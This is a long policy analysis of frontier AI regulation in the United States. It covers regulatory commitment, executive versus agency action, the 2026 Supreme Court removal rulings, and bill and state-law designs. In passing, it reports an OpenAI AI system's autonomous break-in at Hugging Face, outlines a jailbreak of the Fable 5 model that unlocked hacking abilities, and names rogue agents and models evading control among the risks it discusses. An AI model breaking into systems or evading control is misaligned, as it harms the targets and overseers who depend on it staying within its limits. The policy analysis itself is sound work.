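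Officials who deal with the same companies for years have a small incentive to keep their word, because breaking it would hurt their reputation. But their promises don't bind their successors, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, looked for the same problem in telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Once a company has laid its cables, it can't take them back, so a government may be tempted to force its prices down. They found that many regulatory procedures worked well enough as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not happen. A later paper, *The Institutions of Regulation*, concludes from this that the details of pricing and competition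 rules matter only once such restraints are in place.

These results support restraint, but restraint does not require an independent agency. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) attributed Britain's regulatory commitment to its courts' habit of upholding contracts, and found that this commitment survived changes of regulators and officials. Even so, governments have often chosen independent agencies. Europe had few in the early 1980s and many by 2000. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) found that governments set them up partly to reassure investors in privatized utilities and partly to protect their policies from the next government.

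In the United States, the independent agency has lost much of its value as a commitment because the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will. Sunstein (2026), a law professor, calls for a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* and suggests that a president might publicly promise not to fire its members without cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise, and Kydland and Prescott would expect a president to break it. Duties written into the statute would last longer. Kornbluh proposes firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them, like those Congress set for hazardous waste. A new president could not repeal these provisions without Congress.

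Levy and Spiller also found that commitment may require inflexible rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances. But someone has to anticipate those circumstances, which is hard with a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

### The case for executive action

A president can act on a threat the same day. If Fable 5 had really been a cyber weapon in public hands, few people would have wanted to wait for a hearing. Creating a regulator also takes time, and the technology may advance too quickly to wait for one. Under the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, most measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once, so even its sponsors see a need for quick executive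 decisions.

Informal pressure can also be quick. By early December, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence had set deadlines for the September accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. Getting this far took about nine weeks. However, the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

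Secrecy is another reason to keep the decision close to the president. Intelligence officers might learn that a foreign service is using an American model to prepare an attack, and they could lose their source if they had to explain this in public. The president can also weigh the danger against a trade negotiation or a military operation that a technical regulator knows nothing about. Rasser's proposal to lend NSA staff to the new agency and give it a secure computing facility would meet part of this objection. Federal judges already read classified evidence, and a regulator can keep secrets too if Congress equips it to, but it would still not have the president's full view of foreign policy.

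Flexibility may be the strongest practical argument for executive action. Between early 2025 and September 2026, the administration shifted its focus from removing AI rules to jailbreaks and then to rogue agents. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that technological change had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. If Congress had turned those ideas into detailed law, developers might now be complying with rules for the wrong danger. A statute can leave the details to an agency, but rulemaking is also slow.

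There is also a democratic argument for executive action. Voters elect the president and will blame the president if an AI model causes a disaster. Commissioners are unelected, and their terms may outlast the government that appointed them. On this view, the president should have the power to prevent the disaster, and protecting a commission from the president also protects it from voters.

This is a good argument for letting a president set policy, but a weaker one for secret decisions about individual companies, because voters cannot judge decisions they don't know about. In August, according to Gao, three men were jointly leading the White House's AI oversight, with no single official in charge. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters cannot punish him directly at the next election.

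### Whether existing agencies and laws are enough

Some opponents of a new regulator would rather rely on existing law. When Trump presented the accord in September, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not the culprit uses AI, and agencies that oversee medicines or banks know the dangers in their fields better than a general AI office would. Existing law may apply to developers too. A group of lawyers has sued OpenAI under a California computer-crime law over its AI's break-in at the company Hugging Face, and argues that the system's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

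These laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. The FBI can arrest a person who releases a pathogen, but it has no general power to inspect the AI model that person used. The June order was an attempt to make do with existing law, and much of the trouble arose because export controls are poorly suited to a hosted model.

The other objection is that a new agency would slow progress. Critics often cite nuclear power, where approvals came to take years. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong rival model, Kimi K3, in July, David Sacks, who still advises Trump, blamed America's habit of "tying itself in knots", including its push for government approval of models. An American approval rule could delay Anthropic's releases while leaving Moonshot free to sell outside the United States. Delay can also reduce safety, since defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws.

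Rasser answers that a 30-day review would mostly overlap with the testing developers already do, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not a sudden shutdown. This is plausible for a well-staffed agency, but if the agency had a queue of models and too few testers, 30 days could easily become 90. Sacks's objection therefore applies much more strongly to an agency that must approve every release than to one that acts only when someone brings evidence of a serious flaw.

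### The June dispute under a statute

The table shows how the Fable 5 case might have proceeded if Congress had passed a law of this narrower kind before June 2026. All the time limits are invented, though some resemble those that Rasser and the Atlantic Council propose.

| Step | Invented time limit | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Copy to the developer within 2 hours | Amazon files its prompts and the model's answers with the regulator on Friday, June 12. Anthropic gets a copy. |
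| Temporary order with written findings | 24 hours after filing | Staff repeat the test on Fable 5 and on rival models. On Saturday they order Anthropic to block the technique and search its records for misuse. |
| Technical panel | 7 days after the order | Three experts with no stake in Anthropic, Amazon or their rivals report on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. |
| Final remedy | 10 days after the order | The regulator chooses the mildest measure that deals with the danger the panel found. |
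| Expiry | 10 days after the order | The temporary order lapses on June 23 unless the regulator renews it with new evidence. |
| Appeal | First ruling within 5 days | Anthropic can ask a federal appeals court to suspend any order. |

If the panel agreed with Anthropic that much weaker models could write the same attack code, the remedy would be a patch and some monitoring, the mildest of the graduated remedies Rasser proposes. Fable 5 would have stayed online throughout. If the panel confirmed the officials' claim that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the regulator could suspend public access and would have a written record to defend its decision in court.

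In that more dangerous case, the procedure would have been slower. Commerce got the models offline on Friday evening, but the regulator's order would have come on Saturday, and attackers could have used the extra hours. Congress could let officials suspend a model first and explain themselves a day later. But cautious officials might then suspend first every time, because they would take the blame for an attack, while the company would bear the cost of a needless shutdown.

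An appeal might also drag on. The actual dispute ended in 18 days, partly because Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, but a company with good lawyers and a model still earning money could fight for months. The government would also lose bargaining power. Anthropic made its promises while trying to get an open-ended order lifted. A regulator limited to one flaw and ten days could not have demanded as much, and some of those promises may make the public safer.

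Treating companies equally could have widened the restrictions. If GPT-5.5 had the same weakness, a regulator that suspended Fable 5 would have had to explain why it left OpenAI's model alone, and might have suspended both. Companies might also time complaints for just before a rival's launch. The timetable also depends on skilled testers and three independent experts being available on a Friday night, which would be hard for an office with 30 staff to arrange.

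## What makes a regulator independent after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

Even a statute with firm deadlines leaves some decisions to the people who run the regulator. If a president could dismiss them for refusing to suspend a disfavored company's model, few would keep refusing. Congress used to guard against this with removal protection, which allowed dismissal only for a stated cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. The Court's reasoning applies to almost any agency that could regulate AI developers.

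### Removal protection before the ruling

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but the only way it mentions of removing them is impeachment. Members of the first Congress debated the question in 1789 and chose wording for the new departments that assumed the president could remove officials alone. The 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission instead allowed the president to remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words for the FTC in 1914. The FTC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to one party.

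The Supreme Court at first seemed hostile to such limits. President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that presidents must be able to remove the officials who carry out the laws for them.

Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the justices unanimously made an exception for the FTC. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled for the estate, reasoning that the FTC did not really use executive power. They called its work "quasi-legislative" when it reported to Congress or filled in the details of a law, and "quasi-judicial" when it advised a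 court or heard a case. Congress could therefore bar the president from firing commissioners without cause.

Congress went on to protect the heads of dozens of agencies in this way. Removal protection stops a president from firing party loyalists as well as experts. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in 2026 that Humphrey's own main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated.

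### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them only that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

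Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the clause of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to a president. He argued that the framers chose one person over a council because voters cannot tell whom to blame when several people are in charge. One person cannot enforce every law, so officials use the president's power for the president. If the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against the president's wishes, and voters could no longer hold the president responsible for what they did. Roberts concluded that the executive power includes the power to dismiss officials, and that Congress cannot take that power away.

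He then found that the FTC uses executive power in three ways. It writes rules that bind private companies, it investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and it sues in federal court. He wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

Roberts also doubted that removal protection takes the politics out of regulation. He argued that an agency insulated from the president often just becomes more subservient to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article that made the same point by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

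Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that because the Constitution contains no rule on removal, Congress and the president may settle the matter between them, and that they had done so for about 140 years by creating commissions like the FTC. She accepted that officials should be accountable to the president but thought that continuity and impartiality mattered too. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they named its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a member who neglected the job. The commission's priorities did change from one administration to the next.

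Her most practical complaint is that Congress gave these agencies wide powers because it expected them to be independent, and now cannot easily take the powers back. Gorsuch, who voted with Roberts, shares this concern. A president would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by a simple majority. Gorsuch also worries about agencies acting together. A company out of favor with the White House might fend off one agency's investigation, only to face a new rule from a second agency and charges from a third. Anthropic had already been in conflict in the same year with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, both of which presidents controlled before the ruling.

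### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court exempted the Federal Reserve from the principle it had just announced. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices held that the governors' removal protection is constitutional and that Cook could not be removed before she had received an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. They did not decide whether the allegation was sufficient cause.

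Roberts wrote this opinion too, and he relied on history. In 1791 the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even the suspicion of political manipulation would weaken confidence in such a bank. When Congress chartered a second national bank in 1816, it let the president appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to these two banks.

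Another reason for the distinction is hard to find. Sotomayor noted that the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like ordinary law enforcement. She asked why the founders' dislike of political interference should count only where money is concerned. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

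An AI regulator could make Hamilton's argument about suspicion, since developers and foreign governments may also distrust test results that a politician could have altered. This probably would not persuade the Court, because frontier AI regulation has no founding-era precedent. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and thinks the justices might look for such a precedent before they allow another.

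### What Congress could still create for AI

Congress can still create a five-member AI commission and designate it as independent, but a president could probably dismiss its members at will if the commission wrote binding rules for developers, fined them or took them to court. The Cato Institute (2026) expects each new president to remove commissioners who are likely to block the administration's agenda, which would end the stability that bipartisan commissions used to provide. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes that an independent federal AI agency is no longer an option.

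The opinion leaves two narrow openings for protecting officials from removal. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he repeated an older distinction between suing people and merely investigating and informing. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a body that tests frontier models and publishes the results but cannot order a developer to do anything. If that body could force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, however, it would be enforcing a law against a private party, and courts might strike down the protection. A body that relied on consent would be in much the same position as CAISI, except that its leaders would be harder to remove.

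The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. A similar tribunal could hear developers' appeals against an AI regulator and correct politically motivated orders, but it could do nothing if the president told the regulator to leave a company alone.

Sunstein, who ran President Obama's White House office for reviewing regulations, published his proposal for an AI Regulatory Commission on September 11, ten weeks after the ruling. He sees a good argument for independence in principle but thinks Congress probably no longer has the authority to grant it, though he doesn't rule it out. As a fallback, he would have the president publicly promise not to fire members without cause.

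The commission could demand regular reports from AI companies, investigate them, fine them and write rules. It would usually weigh costs against benefits when writing rules, and courts could review the fines and the rules. It would report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a separate classified version, and could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein describes the whole list as tentative, and he is undecided on whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund the commission.

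His unenforceable promise may be worth more than it seems. Gorsuch points out in a footnote that no statute formally protects members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from removal, and that they were generally independent anyway. But that custom lasted while courts assumed the members were protected, and courts can no longer assume that. Even protections written into law did not hold in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*, written before the ruling, found that the administration was effectively treating them as nonbinding.

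### Other sources of independence

Without removal protection, an AI regulator would have to rely on other safeguards. The ruling did not strike down any of those in the table, but some of them worked only because the president could not fire officials.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How politicians can defeat it | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | A new president replacing every member at once | Dismiss members early, or leave seats empty when terms end | Severe: a term now limits how long members may stay but does not guarantee that they can |
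| Limits on members from one party | One party holding every seat | Dismiss the other party's members, or appoint sympathetic people from it | Severe: the limits stand, but a president can empty the other party's seats |
| Required qualifications | Appointments of people who know nothing about AI | Pick a loyalist with the right résumé | None directly |
| Funding outside yearly appropriations | Budget cuts as punishment for an unwelcome decision | Repeal the funding, or appoint a head who will not use it | None directly |
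| Duty to publish reasons | Unexplained favors and penalties | Give vague reasons, or apply pressure by telephone | None directly |
| Court review | Orders that break the law or ignore the evidence | Do nothing, since courts seldom force an agency to act | None directly |
| Civil-service staff | Dismissal of experts for unwelcome findings | Reclassify their jobs, or abolish them | Unsettled |
| Enforcement by states | A federal decision to leave the law unenforced | Pass a federal law that takes the power away from states | None directly |

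The ruling weakened fixed terms and party limits most. Rebecca Slaughter (2026), in *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter*, treats the party limit and removal protection as parts of one design, and what happened at the FTC after her dismissal supports this view. By the time of the ruling, the commission had two members left, both Republicans. Sotomayor warned that a president could go further and fire members until only the chair remained.

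Congress could try to repair the party limit through voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a bare majority of votes. If an AI commission had five members, at most three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party would need at least one outside vote. But a president could dismiss the two outsiders, leaving three members who could not legally act, which would suit a president who wanted no regulation. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, had no quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up.

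Such paralysis would be dangerous in a body that may have to stop a release within hours. The law could let the chair alone issue a short emergency order but require four votes to extend it. It could also require four votes to exempt a particular company. These rules would make favoritism difficult while still letting the commission act quickly in a crisis.

Funding that Congress doesn't control can also protect an agency. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which draws on the Federal Reserve's earnings instead of yearly appropriations. An AI regulator with its own income could survive a hostile Congress, although fees from developers would risk making it dependent on industry. But the CFPB's head has to request the money, and in February 2025 its acting head, a Trump appointee, told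 the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new funds for the next quarter. Independent funding therefore protects an agency much better from Congress than from a president who can choose who runs it.

Duties to explain decisions are legally more secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules such as those requiring agencies to take comments and give reasons. These duties help expose favoritism after a decision is announced, but they do less to counter pressure applied earlier. A February 2025 executive order extended White House review to draft rules from many independent agencies, so a commission may publish reasons for a decision the White House made. The Eno Center for Transportation's *What's Next for Independent Regulatory Agencies?* concluded even before the ruling that agency chairs would follow the administration's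 policies.

Protecting the staff from being fired may matter more for AI than protecting the commissioners. A commissioner who wants to hide a dangerous test result needs the people who ran the test to cooperate, and they are freer to refuse if they cannot be fired for it. Most federal employees have this protection, which rests partly on an 1886 precedent that the Court did not mention in its discussion of the FTC. Sotomayor sees little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to top officials, and the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic also applied to lower-level employees. Presidents can also reduce job protections without a new ruling. According to Gorsuch, a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands more positions into a category of policy jobs that lacks the usual protection.

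Presidents cannot dismiss federal judges or state officials, and state officials, unlike judges, can start a case. Congress sometimes lets state attorneys general enforce a federal law, as it did with the 1998 law on children's online privacy, and it could do the same for a law on frontier models. If a federal commission ignored a violation, California or Texas could still sue. However, state attorneys general are also politicians, most of them elected, and few have staff who could evaluate a model. They might also interpret the same duty differently from state to state. Still, a president who wanted to protect a developer from all of them would need an act of Congress or a favorable court ruling.

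Some people would look outside government instead. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman sees the ruling as an opportunity for independent verification of AI companies. He runs an organization that promotes such verification.

### Evidence on whether independence changes results

All of this effort is worthwhile only if independent regulators achieve something that others don't. The best-known evidence comes from central banks. A government facing an election is tempted to stimulate the economy even if prices rise later, so economists expected independent central banks to keep inflation lower. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988, using a scale of independence from 1 to 4. Germany and Switzerland had the highest score and average inflation of about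 3% a year. New Zealand, with the lowest score, had 7.6%, and Spain, with the next lowest, had 8.5%. Independence had no clear link to growth or unemployment, so it seemed that countries could have lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

A correlation across sixteen countries cannot show that central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a financial industry with enough political influence to demand stable prices will get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that let prices rise quickly, whatever the central bank's legal status. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found that independence explained little once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade.

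Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher if central bank governors lost their jobs more often. This suggests that actual dismissals matter more than the wording of a statute, although high inflation may also cause dismissals.

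Studies of utility regulators are closer to the AI case, because these agencies make decisions about particular companies. Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, examined the fees that new telephone companies paid to connect calls through the former national monopoly in 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003. The fees were higher where the government still owned much of the monopoly, as one would expect if officials favored their own investment, but the effect was smaller where the regulator was more independent. This is fairly good evidence that independence limits favoritism. It is less clear that independence would do so for AI, where a government may favor a company because it needs the company's models or likes its chief executive.

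*The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) tests the effect of regulatory governance on investment, using data from 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. Countries with better regulatory arrangements had significantly more generating capacity per person, even after allowing for privatization and competition, and the benefit grew as the regulator gained experience. But the index of regulatory arrangements combined separation from the ministry with three other features: a regulatory law, funding from license fees, and freedom from civil-service pay scales. The result therefore supports the four features together, and the last two may matter especially to an AI regulator that has to compete with developers for staff. Governments that reform their regulators may also be making other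 changes that attract investors, which would exaggerate the effect.

None of these studies measured safety. Inflation figures are published every month, so people can soon tell if a central bank is giving in to political pressure, but an AI regulator could approve unsafe models for years before anything went wrong. The case for independence in AI therefore rests more on the evidence about favoritism than on any record of preventing accidents.

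A regulator's legal independence may not match its independence in practice. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) examined 16 Western European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013), however, found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. Politicians can also respond to formal independence by appointing allies. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) studied nearly 700 senior appointments in 16 Western European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency was formally more independent. Governments have more reason to appoint allies when they cannot fire regulators later. By that logic, American presidents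 now have slightly less need to choose loyalists for a commission, because they can dismiss commissioners they are unhappy with.

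## What a frontier AI regulator would do, from registration to penalties

A regulator can use only the powers that a statute gives it. Several American proposals from 2026 set out those powers in detail, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already passed laws. Under most of these designs, a developer registers, writes a safety plan, tests its models, releases them and reports what goes wrong, roughly in that order, and the government can penalize it for breaking the rules. The designs differ most on whether anyone outside the company can stop a release.

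### The bills and laws

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released on June 4. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the 269-page draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years. It would also write CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. Many observers did not expect the draft to leave committee, according to the law firm ArentFox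 Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

Obernolte's office announced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined as sponsors. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee session on the bill that month.

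The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

In June, the developer Anthropic (2026) published its own design, the *Advanced AI Framework*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that laws requiring companies to disclose their tests were right for 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but are no longer enough.

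The state laws are mostly of this older kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, followed a stronger bill that the governor vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the newer bill's approach "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers, will administer it. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the toughest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law.

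The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them.

### Which developers the law covers

A law can pick out developers by the computation they use, by their size or by what their models can do. The FRONTIER Act combines the first two. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, and it needs a safety plan and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and only these companies need a licensed outside body to judge whether their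 safety plans are good enough.

Size thresholds spare universities and start-ups, and accountants can check them. But because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and had no revenue would not count as large. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

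The computing threshold will also go out of date as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system, who must review the thresholds every two years but may only raise them, not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

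A capability threshold would avoid this, and Anthropic's framework suggests that one may be needed later. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. If the test is secret, as under Trump's June order, the developer cannot find out on its own. The EU has the most sensible compromise so far. Its AI Act sets a computing threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model below it based on the model's capabilities or number of users.

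### Registration

A regulator can refuse a license, but it has to accept a properly completed registration. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's offices, contacts and main owners, which for a privately held company means anyone with 5% or more. The bill does not let the Under Secretary reject a company for being unsafe. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

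Registering companies costs little and gives officials a contact for emergencies, but it gives them little information about upcoming models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can wait until the day it releases a new model to publish its report on it. The EU registers models as well as companies. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may be months before the model is finished.

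The penalty for not registering is also light. The FRONTIER Act sets it at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

### The safety plan

In its safety plan, a developer describes which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires the developer to write, publish and follow this plan. This approach uses the developer's knowledge of its own models, but it also lets the developer decide how strict its plan is.

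The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls this rulemaking power "narrow". The bill already lists the topics a plan must cover, including how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

The bill adds a substantive test for the largest developers, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

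Regulators often weigh benefits against risks, but doing so for frontier AI could permit very risky models. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass if officials simply compared that with the expected benefits. A company could also get a riskier model approved by raising its estimate of the benefits, and nobody has reliable figures for the benefits or the risks. Under Anthropic's framework, the test is only whether a significant risk of catastrophe remains once safeguards are in place, however useful the model is. That is easier to apply, though somebody still has to decide what "significant" means.

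The government could also write the safeguards itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal published in November 2026, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required protections. Biologists already use such a scale, handling more dangerous germs in laboratories with higher biosafety levels. A common scale would stop companies from choosing their own limits. But the agencies would have six months to publish it, and evaluators have not yet agreed on how to measure some of the dangers it would cover. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King prefers to keep detailed technical standards out of the law because the best practices change quickly.

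### Who does the testing

Government staff are the obvious choice to test models because they have no commercial interest in the result and can use classified knowledge of how attackers work. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that they have to do the testing at first anyway, because an independent private market does not exist yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over. The weakness of government testing is capacity, since CAISI is small and developers can pay the same people much more.

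Illinois instead makes developers use independent auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for all large developers. The bill's yearly audit covers only whether a company has substantially followed its own safety plan. An auditor can check this with ordinary professional methods, but a company with a weak plan can pass every year.

Auditors may also go easy on a company that can replace them. The FRONTIER Act prohibits auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and developers from tying an auditor's fee to the findings. But a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat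 supports both ideas.

The third option is "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways of meeting the government's targets, and the government would check their results and take away the licenses of those that fell short. A private regulator could pay competitive salaries and change its methods without a year of rulemaking.

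This depends on a target the government can measure. If private firms regulated car safety, officials could count the deaths each year. AI catastrophes should be far too rare to count, so a lax regulator could keep its license for years and attract customers by being lax. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

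The FRONTIER Act's "independent verification organizations" come close to this idea. Each very large developer would hire one to judge whether its safety plan and other precautions were adequate, which is harder than checking whether it had followed the plan. The verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings. A verifier would lose its license if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored. Because it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, the risk of losing its license would be the main deterrent to careless work.

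However, the bill's duty to hire a verifier might never take effect. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that has room for a client. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find every element of the applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are acceptably safe. Given the state of the science, a conscientious official might be unable to reach that finding for any applicant. An official who wanted no oversight could also block the duty by licensing nobody.

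### The decision on release

None of the laws now in force requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The table shows where outsiders could intervene.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside testing | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Nobody, though the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not required | Nobody, though the attorney general can seek fines |
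| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | The AI Office, or experts it appoints, may test a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
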